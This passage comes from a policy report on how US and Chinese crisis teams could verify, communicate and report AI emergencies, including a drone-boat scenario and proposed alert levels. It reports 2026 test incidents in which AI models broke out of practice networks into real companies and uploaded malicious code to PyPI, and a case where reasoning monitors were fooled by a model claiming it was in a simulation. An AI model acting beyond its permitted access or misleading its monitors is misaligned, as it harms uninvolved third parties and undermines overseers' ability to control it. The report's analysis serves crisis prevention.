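Dong thinks it is nearly impossible for a leader to ask an angry public to wait for forensic work, and proposes that the two governments give each other a few hours to consult before either responds politically. Washington could make the wait easier by publishing small facts as it confirms them, such as when its representative met Taiwan's president. It should not call the video fake until it has such a fact, because a government that dismisses a genuine video will have trouble persuading anyone next time.

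### What if there is no time?

A six-step check may be too slow for a real attack, which is a serious problem for missile warnings. Brzezinski believed that Carter would have only three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Most other AI emergencies leave more time. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Emergency | Time before somebody must act | What the team could finish |
|---|---|---|
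| Missile warning | Minutes | A comparison with sensor data already on screen |
| Drone boat approaching a ship | Twenty minutes | A visual check and a call to the operators |
| Forged video | A few hours | Everything except full forensic tests |
| False report about a ship's cargo | Hours or days | All six steps |
| AI agent inside a network | Hours or days, if defenders can contain it | All six steps, while the defenders work |

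For missile warnings, people have to do most of the checking in advance by finding out which sensors each display depends on and where two displays could share an error. Officers in 1979 and 1980 could spot contradictions quickly because they had both direct sensor data and NORAD's processed version. An AI system that merges all the sensors into one picture could prevent officers from making that comparison. Designers should keep the separate readings visible, even if the merged picture is usually better.

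Officers can also take precautions that are easy to undo. In June 1980 the bomber crews started their engines but did not taxi or take off. Afterwards the bomber command would no longer prepare its aircraft based on a single display alone. It would wait for NORAD to express confidence in the warning or for direct sensor data, according to *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980), a Pentagon talking paper.

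The Chinese captain has a similar option. If he turns his ship away, he gains time and learns something about the boat, because a drifting boat would probably keep to its course, while an attacker would follow him. Being followed would not prove an attack, since a faulty navigation system could also steer the boat towards the ship. But turning away is a better use of two minutes than studying the software's label. A hurried approval may not be a check. *Preventing Blind Trust*, by Jeong and Yeo, cites reports that Israeli operators spent as little as 20 seconds reviewing each target that an AI system had selected.

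### Holding messages

A government that needs time to check can send a holding message, which says only that it is looking into something and when it will write again. Washington might write to Beijing about the video: "We have seen the video posted at 09:10. We are checking it and have reached no conclusion. We will contact you again by 12:00."

Such a message doesn't commit anyone to an explanation that may prove wrong. Leaders could approve the wording in advance and let a duty officer send it, which would be especially useful in Beijing, where officials otherwise wait for their leaders to decide. Washington and Moscow prepared for urgent nuclear messages with a protocol they signed in 1976, which seems to have stayed secret until 2013, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

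A holding message can also explain precautions that the other side can see. If aircraft take off while a team is still checking a warning, the message should say that they are a precaution. After the November 1979 alarm appeared in the American press, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". He was especially worried by reports that nobody had told the top American leaders about the warning. The administration's reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable", and Moscow complained about the reply's tone. After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, and a US official could not promise that they wouldn't.

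The receiver of a holding message may still suspect a trick, since a government preparing an attack would also like its opponent to wait. The message therefore works best alongside an action the other side can observe, such as keeping warships away from the drone boat. The message can also give away secrets. If American officials had told Beijing they were checking a report about a Chinese ship's cargo, they would have revealed that they were watching the ship, although Beijing might then have offered evidence of what was on board.

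The team must also send its second message at noon, as it promised, even if it has learned nothing new. Otherwise the other side may assume the worst.

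## Who should sit on an AI crisis body, and what should it be able to decide?

The most workable arrangement is probably a crisis management team in each capital. Each team would have a duty officer who can answer the other side at any hour, but it would have no power to commit either government. Most published proposals are compatible with this, although few specify who would be on duty. No publicly known proposal for a US-China body to handle AI emergencies uses the term "crisis management team" or "decision committee". The nearest phrases are "crisis management mechanism", from the industry analyst Paul Triolo, and "assessment and crisis-management mechanisms", from Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University.

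There are three main designs: two national teams with matching contact points, a standing dialogue that also deals with incidents, and a joint centre.

### Two national teams with matching contact points

Karson and Koh offer the most detailed plan for matching contact points. The State Department would lead for the United States, with technical knowledge from CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. For China, either the foreign ministry would lead with support from the Cyberspace Administration, or the Cyberspace Administration would lead so that messages reach engineers sooner. The two sides would exchange only technical facts, without assigning blame, trading intelligence or arguing about AI policy.

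This plan suits an AI agent running out of control in a Chinese network, because CAISI could call the company that built the agent while Chinese engineers described what it was doing. The plan suits the drone boat less well, because the people who understand the boat work for the navy and its contractor.

Qi (2026), in *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, gives a similar job to a channel for military AI. Qi, who teaches at Peking University, thinks the channel should "verify whether a dangerous AI-related anomaly is real, local, degraded, spoofed, or spreading" rather than try to solve the crisis. A Chinese commander would want that information about the boat, since a fault in one boat is much less alarming than one spreading through a fleet.

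In an article for China-US Focus, Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, suggests adding an arrangement for urgent cases of AI-generated content to existing crisis mechanisms instead of creating a new office. This would be quick to set up, but the response to a forged video would then depend on the same channels that Beijing did not answer in 2022 and 2023.

### A standing dialogue that also handles incidents

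Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, another IAPS proposal, would give a permanent dialogue four functions:

1. Develop shared definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents.
2. Share information routinely about risks, incidents and each country's own rules.
3. Establish procedures for notifying each other of incidents.
4. Consult after an incident and review what happened.

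Godek and Elmgren propose a dialogue led by appointed representatives of the two governments. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists, covering both military and civilian matters. The two governments would introduce the structure in phases. Godek and Elmgren adapt the format from the MMCA, the military talks on safety at sea, and argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something practical. For military AI in the physical world, including the drone boat, they would adapt the existing defence channels.

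Most of this work happens before or after an emergency. The dialogue would write the notification procedure, but someone else would have to be on duty to use it, so the proposal complements Elmgren and Koh's plan. Karson Elmgren co-wrote both, so they are not independent endorsements. The review after an incident is the most useful addition. If a warning about the boat took two hours to reach the Chinese captain, the subgroup could find out where it was delayed.

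*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), proposes a more modest arrangement. Technical specialists from government agencies would meet often to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without either side having to trade concessions. The commentary also suggests that the two governments could "perhaps" promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened, which is the only part of the proposal that deals with emergencies.

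They reject Triolo's mechanism as too ambitious for the next phase. As they describe it, the two governments would draw red lines around AI-enabled hacking, biological risks, autonomous weapons that escalate a conflict, stolen models, and use by third parties. With red lines, a crisis team would know in advance which events the other government considers intolerable. But negotiating them could take years, and a duty officer can report that a boat has broken down without them.

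Chinese experts have made equally specific proposals. The newsletter *AI Safety in China* collected several in May 2026 in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She wants exchanges on safety testing, a dialogue on terminology, scenario exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. A later article from CISS proposes organising the talks around misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and risks to society as a whole.

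Cai Cuihong of Fudan University writes that China would exchange incident reports and testing methods on equal terms, but would not accept being "folded passively into" rules that Washington had defined alone. For a crisis body, this probably means equal delegations and procedures that the two sides draft together. Cai also thinks AI governance must not become a closed club and must include developing countries. Karson and Koh prefer a body with only two members, because a larger group would bring more political agendas. Two members make sense for an emergency line, and other countries could still take part in broader talks.

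The Chinese proposals differ on how soon to involve the military. Qi wants regular channels on military AI and would treat the subject as seriously as nuclear weapons. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun advises the two governments to build on principles they already share rather than rush into substantive military talks. Starting with shared principles may be easier, but it would postpone work on cases like the drone boat.

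Americans who have taken part in official talks are less hopeful about progress than those who study AI safety. ChinaTalk asked both groups to rate twelve possible topics for a US-China dialogue. Both thought cooperation was valuable, but the veterans of official talks gave only two topics, one of them nuclear risk, a better than even chance of progress.

### A joint centre

In a joint centre, American and Chinese staff would share a room and the same information. No detailed current plan for one is publicly known. Sun's reply to Sisson comes closest, suggesting "joint situational awareness frameworks" and ways to judge in real time whether a weapon system's activation is hostile. *Incident reporting*, an undated policy proposal, would have developers from both countries review incident reports together, with the hope of creating an international institute later.

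For a few weeks around New Year 2000, when many people feared that computers would misread the date, Russian officers monitored missile-warning data alongside Americans in Colorado. Later that year the American and Russian presidents agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened, partly because of disputes over taxes and legal liability.

A Chinese officer in a joint room who saw the American staff trying to regain control of the boat might believe in the malfunction sooner than one who only received a message. But both governments would worry about spying, and each would wonder what the other was not showing. Washington and Beijing could still try a temporary joint room during an exercise with many uncrewed vessels.

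The table compares the designs. Where the proposals are silent, the entries are judgements.

| | Two national teams | Standing dialogue | Joint centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Diplomats and technical officials, separately in each capital | Appointed heads, with officials, industry and cybersecurity specialists in subgroups | Officers and engineers from both countries |
| Mandate | Exchange facts about an incident | Agree on terms and procedures, share information, review incidents | Watch shared data and interpret it together |
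| Rhythm | Always on duty, with routine messages | Scheduled meetings, perhaps twice a year | Always on duty |
| Authority | Send and acknowledge facts | Recommend changes to both governments | Report to both capitals |
| Link to leaders | Through each team's own ministry | Through the appointed heads | Through two national chiefs, whose orders may conflict |
| Main weakness | Each side may disbelieve the other's facts | Too slow during an emergency | Needs more trust than exists |

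### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers as a staffing model

In September 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, and opened them the next year. Each government runs its own. The American centre is part of the State Department, and the Soviet one was part of the defence ministry. Karson and Koh note that a State Department official directs the American centre and that the deputy is a senior active-duty military officer, traditionally from the Air Force. They suggest an AI centre modelled on this one, with a deputy from CAISI.

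Staff are on duty at the centres day and night. Most of their messages follow a fixed format. A notice of a missile test, for example, gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land, so the officer receiving it can read the facts without interpreting a diplomat's tone. The centres pass messages to the officials who negotiate and manage crises, but have no authority to do either themselves.

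These limits have helped the link survive bad relations. When Russia suspended the New START arms treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the notices required by the treaty but said it would still announce ballistic missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The United States and Russia also extended the link to cyber incidents in 2013, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow about interference in the American election. Moscow received the warning but continued to deny interfering.

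A similar AI centre would need 15 to 18 people in each capital to keep a watch officer, an engineer and a translator on duty around the clock. Covering each post for all 168 hours of the week takes at least four people working 40 hours each, and five or six once leave and training are included.

The body would also need routine work, because officers who regularly send messages about matters such as software tests are less likely to make a mistake with the first urgent one. Arms treaties gave the American and Soviet centres a steady flow of notices, but the United States and China have no comparable treaties. Karson and Koh would keep their channel in use with regular exchanges outside emergencies. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, also argue that the two governments need a habit of talking.

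### Do the governments need capable agencies first?

The Asia Society warns that without capable agencies, leaders who endorse cooperation will get only "a channel rather than a process". Its roadmap lists five functions that a government must combine: testing models, judging threats to national security, weighing the effects on industry, conducting diplomacy, and obtaining a political decision. No agency in either country combines all five. The people who can test an advanced model are usually not the people who can give orders, a problem the roadmap calls an "expertise-authority gap".

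A Chinese engineer might have struggled to find a steady counterpart at CAISI in 2026. In April the White House forced out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while the government carried out a new executive order. China's foreign ministry can speak to foreigners, but the Asia Society finds that it lacks the technical staff, rank and budget to direct the security, industrial and military bodies that matter most.

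The 2024 talks in Geneva are the main evidence for this argument, but experts disagree about what went wrong. The Asia Society blames both governments for sending generalists without technical capacity. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the United States sent technical experts and China sent political officials, so the conversation turned to politics and trade. Both leaders of the American delegation worked on technology policy, which may explain why it looked technical to one observer and generalist to another. Both accounts support a delegation that includes people who test models and people with political authority.

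Karson and Koh concede that neither country has a good domestic system for collecting incident reports, but they would open the channel anyway because waiting for mature systems could take too long. A China-US Focus article calls an AI incidents hotline "of questionable value", given how earlier channels performed, and describes unofficial talks as more promising.

Who should sit on the body depends on its task. An office could start acknowledging messages and passing the boat's position to the Chinese navy now, without model testers. It would need testers to judge whether an American company's model could have broken out by accident. If the two governments open a channel before they have testers, they should limit it to facts that a duty officer can check.

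### A civilian or a military lead

Supporters of a civilian lead, including Karson and Koh, say that military contacts are usually the first that Beijing cuts. CNAS (2024) adds that far more civilians than soldiers use AI, and that leaving security out of the conversation would make it more candid. The argument for a military lead is speed in the worst cases. Only the armed forces can order a ship to turn, and every civilian office between the American operators and the Chinese captain uses up some of the twenty minutes.

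The Quincy Institute says crisis management should involve the whole government, not just the military. The American nuclear centre has a civilian head and a military deputy, which is a practical way to do that. The deputy should be able to phone an operations centre without asking the head's permission.

The choice of ministry also determines how quickly a report reaches the leaders. A State Department team would report to Marco Rubio, so its warning could reach the president's national security adviser in one step, because Rubio holds both jobs. In Beijing, the Cyberspace Administration has a shorter path to the leadership than the foreign ministry does. It answers to a party commission in which Xi's chief of staff, Cai Qi, holds a position, and the Asia Society expects its warnings about AI to reach the top quickly.

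MacCarthy and Schonander repeat a rumour that Cai may join the talks himself, and they fear that his presence would make a technical exchange political. Triolo thinks Cai's authority would help only if both sides also brought experts on hacking, AI and intelligence, including people from the companies. Someone of Cai's rank belongs on a decision committee rather than a crisis management team, where he might discourage engineers from admitting that they do not know what went wrong.

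### The place of company engineers

If an American AI agent entered a Chinese ministry's network, its developer would have the logs and might be the only party able to stop it. CNAS (2025) finds that expertise in advanced AI is concentrated in a few companies and that the government is trying to catch up. Godek and Elmgren would therefore include industry representatives in their subgroups, and the Asia Society wants a formal way for the companies to contribute.

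A company may also play down its own fault to avoid lawsuits, a fall in its share price or new regulation. The Carnegie Endowment recommends using companies' technical knowledge while keeping their interests in mind. Beijing has a further reason for caution, because leading AI firms work so closely with the US government that they look like part of the American security state. A Chinese official might mistake one of their engineers for an intelligence officer.

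The same difficulty exists in reverse. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence belongs to the network of institutes that represents China in AI safety talks, but the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2025. The Asia Society expects the blacklisting to make the academy's participation awkward.

Company engineers should be on call for their national team but have no seat on the decision committee. They would explain what the model did and carry out an order to shut it down. A government specialist would check the engineers' account before the team sent it to Beijing. *Incident reporting* proposes a joint panel of developers. That panel would work better in the weeks after the emergency, when nobody has to decide within the hour and each side's engineers can challenge the other's explanation.

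### Speaking before the leaders decide

Giving duty officers authority to speak would remove the longest delay in past US-China crises. Karson and Koh like the Cyberspace Administration partly because it could send a notification to technical staff before passing it up the political chain. The objection is that a junior official's wording can bind a government. If an American officer wrote that the navy was "responsible" for a boat, meaning that the navy owned it, Beijing might read that as an admission of guilt.

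A list of permitted actions could satisfy both concerns. The division proposed below is based on the nuclear centres and on how past crises went.

| Level | May do without asking | Must refer upwards |
|---|---|---|
| Duty officer | Acknowledge a message, send a holding message approved beforehand, warn the nearest commander | Any statement about the cause |
| Head of the crisis management team | Send confirmed technical facts, ask the other side questions, correct an earlier message | Blame, apologies and promises |
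| Decision committee | Choose measures that the leader has approved in advance, such as keeping ships away | Force and concessions |
| President | Everything else | |

The team also needs to know who can stop the system that caused the emergency. The navy can stop the boat, but the law is less clear for a commercial model, because companies' testing agreements with CAISI are voluntary. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a model called Fable 5, the US government used an export-control order to restrict foreign access to it, and Anthropic withdrew the model from the public altogether. The government later lifted the order for that model. Export control is poorly suited to an emergency, and a crisis team should not have to look for a legal basis while an agent is spreading.

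A joint body should have none of these powers over either country's forces or companies. Neither president would let foreign officials vote on whether to fire weapons, and a committee of equal delegations would deadlock whenever the two sides disagreed.

### Clearances, deputies and translators

An American team needs people who are cleared to read secret intelligence and who understand advanced models. Few people meet both requirements, but some work for the Energy Department. Since April 2024, its nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to find out whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. Staff from those laboratories could join a crisis team without waiting months for a clearance.

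Team members who know more secrets can safely tell Beijing less. The executive order of June 2026 set up a classified test of models' hacking ability. An officer who knew that a runaway model had passed the test's threshold might have to withhold that result from Beijing, even though it would be the most important fact about the model. Washington could let analysts see everything and show the officer on the channel only what the government may release. That officer might then unknowingly send something misleading, so an analyst should read each message before it goes out.

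Each team's head needs a deputy with the same authority. In Washington, a deputy who is a career official could maintain contacts when a new administration replaces the leadership. In Beijing, where investigations have removed senior officers without warning, a deputy who already knows the American side would be even more valuable. That deputy might also be afraid to act alone, which is another reason to put the deputy's powers in writing.

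Translators should join the team before an emergency and help write its forms. Jeong and Yeo reported in October 2025 that unofficial talks had still not produced a glossary that both sides accepted. The Chinese word 失控 (*shikong*), which Xi used when he warned of "technological loss of control", can describe both a boat that no longer responds to its operators and an AI system that has escaped its makers. A hurried translation could therefore make a report of a broken boat read like a report of an escaped AI. Software could produce a first draft faster than a person, but someone who knows both the language and the technology should check it.

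### Exercises

Experts on both sides want crisis exercises. Xiao suggests scenarios that the two countries work through jointly or in parallel, and Sun wants joint simulations to reduce suspicion. A joint exercise lets officials learn how the other side interprets a message. It also shows each side how slowly the other's government reacts and what evidence convinces it, so participants who know this may deliberately act differently than they would in a crisis.

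Parallel exercises reveal less, because each government works through the same scenario at home and the two compare only the messages they would have sent. An American wargame shows that the format is practical. In NSI's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), a destroyer breaks down in the Taiwan Strait and Chinese forces block the ships that come to help. Two versions of the National Security Council's Deputies Committee, one made up of people and one simulated by GPT-4, received the same scenario and the same updates. The institute's own staff played China. A parallel exercise with Beijing would improve on this by having China's government play its own side.

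Exercises should also teach each side what evidence the other would need. An official involved in unofficial US-China talks told DefenseScoop (2024) that a military will normally assume an incident was intentional, and that the side at fault cannot prove otherwise without extensive earlier work on safety standards and transparency. The official called this "a big eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who saw that discussing principles would not be enough. Colin Kahl's proposal that the two militaries explain how they test AI systems, without sharing code, would provide some of that evidence. If Chinese engineers already knew what an American drone boat does when its navigation fails, they could compare that with what the captain was seeing.

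A drill has to include a sensitive subject, because Beijing answered routine test calls on the Defense Telephone Link far more readily than urgent ones. A better test than a routine call would be to send an unannounced message about an imaginary collision on a Sunday morning and have both sides record how long it takes to reach an officer with the authority to order a ship to move.

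## Which AI incidents should be reported, and would either side report them honestly?

An AI incident deserves an urgent alert when a system that nobody controls could reach the other country's people, armed forces or vital networks. Washington and Beijing would each have good reason to report such an incident honestly if the other side could see it anyway, as with the drone boat, but much less reason if the other side might never notice. Sometimes the system's developer does not notice either. In 2026, AI models broke into outside computer systems during security tests, and in some cases the developer found out months later.

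### What the proposals would cover

A notification threshold is the agreed level of seriousness at which one side must or may alert the other. The official channel has no published threshold, but several proposals suggest what one might include.

Karson and Koh want a new channel because they think the existing ones are too slow and the people who answer them cannot judge how much an AI incident matters. The two governments also lack shared definitions and procedures for such incidents, and political quarrels have repeatedly put the existing channels out of use. The new channel would carry facts about malfunctions, loss of control, unintended cross-border effects, misuse by people outside government, and theft of models by third parties. The governments would use other channels to deal with clearly hostile state acts.

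Excluding hostile acts makes agreement easier, but it could cause problems in the first hours of an incident, when the victim may not know who is responsible. If a Chinese ministry found an American AI agent in its network, it might assume an attack and not use the channel. The exclusion should therefore depend on what the sender knows about its own system, and the victim should be free to ask about the incident through the channel.

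Karson and Koh prefer the word "notification" to "reporting" because sending one would be voluntary. They borrow ideas from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers. Its workshop slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal notice of a particular incident. For a standard form, Karson and Koh point to existing schemes for describing AI incidents, including one from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those schemes are mainly useful for comparing incidents afterwards, and a duty officer with only minutes to act would need something shorter.

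*The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), published by Lawfare, proposes a broader plan, an agreement on military and civilian AI modelled on a 1971 US-Soviet agreement about nuclear accidents. In one example, similar to the drone boat case, an American autonomous system malfunctions in the South China Sea, and the US military wants the PLA to know that its behaviour is unintended. In another, China learns that a civilian AI system in a third country is accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. China would then be reporting a system it does not own, which Bessent's phrase about each side's own "models" would leave out.

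Ruhl also proposes that the two governments announce some events in advance, such as major training runs and the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. Advance notice of a new kind of drone boat could help a Chinese crew recognise one. Notice of training runs looks unlikely now. Ruhl cited as a precedent a 2023 executive order that required American companies to report such runs to their own government, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

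In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing modelled on the Cold War hotline. According to IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026), the two countries would use it after a major AI malfunction, a loss of control over an autonomous system or another serious incident that threatened either country's security. Her six-point plan, which includes the line, would also require independent safety audits of advanced models. The plan has no legal force unless Congress or the president acts on it.

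*U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent described the risks he discussed with He Lifeng as uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups that use AI for cyber or biological threats. None of these lists clearly covers a false AI warning or intelligence report that leads one military to prepare for action, as the false cargo report did in spring 2026.

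### Three levels of alert

A reporting threshold should rest on facts that a duty officer can check, because an officer who must decide whether an incident is "serious" will have to ask a superior. A workable version might have the three levels below, with each deadline starting when the national team learns of the incident.

| Level | Trigger | Deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent: must alert | A system that its operators cannot stop could reach the other side's people, forces or vital networks, or a doubtful AI warning has led to military steps that the other side can see | 15 minutes | The drone boat |
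| Prompt: must alert | A system has entered or damaged something in the other country, but the danger has passed | 24 hours | An AI agent copied a Chinese ministry's data before its developer shut it down |
| Routine: may share | A near miss had no effect in the other country | Next scheduled exchange | An analyst catches a false AI summary before anyone acts on it |

The urgent level has to include intrusions that have done no damage yet. Al-Sayed (2026) warns in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that an attack on military networks could also affect nuclear command systems, because the two are entangled. She adds that the American nuclear policy review of 2022 left open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. So an AI agent that only looked around a command network could alarm officials far more than one that stole a company's customer list.

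Setting the levels too low would also be a problem, because officers who receive ten urgent alerts a day may stop reading them carefully. Most of those reports would go to the routine level instead. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries. It treats compulsory thresholds and voluntary channels as separate tools, and considers near misses separately.

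Requiring reports goes further than Karson and Koh, whose channel would be voluntary, and might worry sceptics of US-China agreements. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but warns against letting the talks move towards enforceable limits on AI. A duty to report would not limit anyone's models, though, and neither government could force the other to obey it. It would mainly give a duty officer a rule to cite when a superior preferred not to report.

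### A first message about the drone boat

The first message should take less than a minute to read. In this example, the boat leaves its patrol area at 06:00 UTC, and the American team writes to Beijing three minutes later.

> This is message 1 of an urgent notice, sent at 06:03 UTC (14:03 Beijing time). An uncrewed US Navy boat is not responding to its operators' commands. The US Navy has not ordered it to approach any vessel. At 06:02 UTC the boat was 9 nautical miles east of a China Coast Guard ship, heading due west at 30 knots. Coordinates follow. It could reach the ship at about 06:20 UTC. It carries no weapons. We do not know the cause and are still trying to stop the boat. Please warn the ship now and advise it to move out of the boat's path. We are sending it the same information by radio. We will write again by 06:10 UTC.

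The Chinese crew can check the boat's position, course and speed on their own radar, which gives them some reason to believe the rest of the message. The message avoids the phrase "loss of control", which is ambiguous in Chinese. It also doesn't state a cause, so a later finding that somebody hacked the boat would not contradict it.

Once both sides expect the line about weapons, Beijing would guess that the boat was armed if the line were missing. A navy that sends armed drone boats on patrol would therefore have to decide beforehand whether to admit in an emergency that they are armed.

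### Testing the levels on the break-ins of 2026

None of the organisations that AI models broke into during the 2026 tests is publicly known to be Chinese. The cases are still a good test of the three levels if one imagines a Chinese company or ministry as the victim.

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems, but it did not yet know who. OpenAI said on 21 July that its agent was responsible, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing might have spent those five days looking for a culprit, and American intelligence would have been an obvious suspect.

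The OpenAI case prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Each time, testers had told a Claude model to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. They had also told it that it had no internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment connected to the internet.

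Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and got into a database of real records. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it in about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

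The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Anthropic found all three on 23 and 24 July and contacted the victims on 27 July. The two victims it managed to reach had not noticed anything. In September, Anthropic disclosed that in August it had found a fourth case, from January, which its first search had missed.

Other developers had similar cases. Meta confirmed one in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's model entered the systems of three companies, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). In a milder case, described in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions online, but the institute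 found no real-world harm.

The table sorts these events by the proposed levels, as if the outside system had been in China. It also includes the false cargo report. The last two columns are judgements.

| Event | Level | Could Washington have warned Beijing in time? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Hugging Face | Urgent during the attack, prompt afterwards | Only if OpenAI had recognised its own agent sooner |
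| Mythos 5's malicious software | Urgent while the software was online, prompt afterwards | No, because nobody at Anthropic knew |
| Opus 4.7 and the research model | Urgent during the attack, prompt afterwards | No, for the same reason |
| Early version of Opus 4.6, January | Urgent during the attack, prompt afterwards | No; Anthropic found it about seven months later |
| Meta and Google models | Prompt, if the danger had passed | Only if the companies had told the government quickly |
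| Mythos 5 in the British test | Routine, if it caused no harm in China | Probably, because the testers knew it was online |
| False report about a Chinese ship | Urgent if US forces moved visibly while officials doubted the report, otherwise routine | Only after somebody began to doubt it |

Most of these events would have qualified for an alert, but nobody was watching the Anthropic runs to send one. Those runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which was long enough for a warning. Anthropic says its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour. Separate monitors that read the model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation.

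Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning a failure to get a model to behave as people intend. By September it had concluded that the models had reasoned with bias and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too much on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. If Washington had passed the July explanation to Beijing as fact, it would have had to retract that explanation weeks later, and Chinese officials might have suspected a cover-up. This is a strong reason to leave the cause out of a first message.

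### Governments know only what companies tell them

When Washington notifies Moscow of a missile test, it is reporting on its own missile. Al-Sayed argues that copying this arrangement for AI is pointless without regulating AI companies, because they hold the information and American checks on their models are voluntary. Her argument does not apply to the drone boat, which the navy owns, but she is largely right about AI agents. Requiring companies to tell their own government within hours when their models enter a system without permission would help more than faster communication with Beijing. Cantwell's plan, which calls for "reporting of serious failures", is a step toward such a requirement.

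Chinese companies disclose less publicly than American ones. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 firms and found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks involving their products. A commentary in Jewish World Review cites a count by Concordia, an AI safety organisation, that found only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results alongside any release in the past year.

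Chinese AI companies may tell Beijing much more than they tell the public. But Washington would find it hard to judge whether Chinese alerts were complete. If the Americans sent twenty alerts and the Chinese sent two, Washington could conclude that China was hiding incidents, while Beijing could conclude that American models were more dangerous.

Chinese developers also let anyone download many of their best models. If a criminal in a third country ran one, the developer and the Chinese government might not hear of it. Bessent told Axios that Beijing had not realised how powerful these models were. He mentioned a case in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. The victims were Chinese, but an American company held the data. Whichever government first learns of an incident should therefore have to send the alert, wherever the model came from.

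### When does honesty pay?

A simple rule shows why a government might stay silent even when an alert could prevent a war. It gains by reporting if

q × p × L > C

where p is the chance that the other side misreads silence, L is the loss that would follow, q is the chance that the other side believes the report and that the report prevents the loss, and C is the cost of revealing a weakness.

Suppose, in invented units, that a government which stays silent has a 5% chance (p) of losing 1,000 (L), and that it loses 20 (C) by reporting. The expected loss from silence is 5% × 1,000 = 50. A report that is certain to work prevents that loss, so the government does better to report. If the report has only a 30% chance of working (q), it saves 15 on average, which is less than 20, and the government does better to say nothing. Reporting breaks even when q is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%.

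The next table keeps L at 1,000 and C at 20 and varies the other two.

| Situation | q | p | q × p × L | Does reporting pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other side trusts the channel | 100% | 5% | 50 | Yes |
| The other side distrusts it | 30% | 5% | 15 | No |
| Distrust, but the incident is in plain view | 30% | 20% | 60 | Yes |
| Trust, but the incident is hidden | 100% | 1% | 10 | No |

The drone boat belongs in the third row. The Chinese crew can see it coming and may well think it is attacking, so even a message that Beijing only half believes is worth sending.

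A low q can mean that Beijing doubts the message or that the message does not reach the captain in time. If Beijing has a 60% chance of believing the message, and a believed message has a 50% chance of reaching the captain in time, q is 30%. Better evidence raises the first probability, and a shorter route to the ship raises the second. Trust will not rise quickly. A former American diplomat writing in ChinaTalk before the September summit described trust as low on both sides, and noted that Chinese state media had accused Washington of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

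The false cargo report fits the last row. The Straits Times reported that one of CNN's sources said it "almost started a war", so the possible loss was enormous. But once officials called off the operation, China had little left to misread. Telling China would have exposed American surveillance and an embarrassing mistake, with almost no immediate benefit to the United States.

Incidents that a government could hide become worth reporting if hiding them is risky enough. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the other side finds out later, and the government would then suffer a loss of trust valued at 50. Silence therefore adds an expected loss of 15. In the last row, reporting would avoid a loss of 10 + 15 = 25, which is more than 20.

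Officers and companies will tend to report less than their country's interest requires. An officer may fear punishment for revealing a fault, and a company may fear lawsuits, while neither would suffer all the harm of a war. The rule does not account for this because it treats a government as a single decision-maker weighing gains against losses.

### How well have states kept earlier promises to report?

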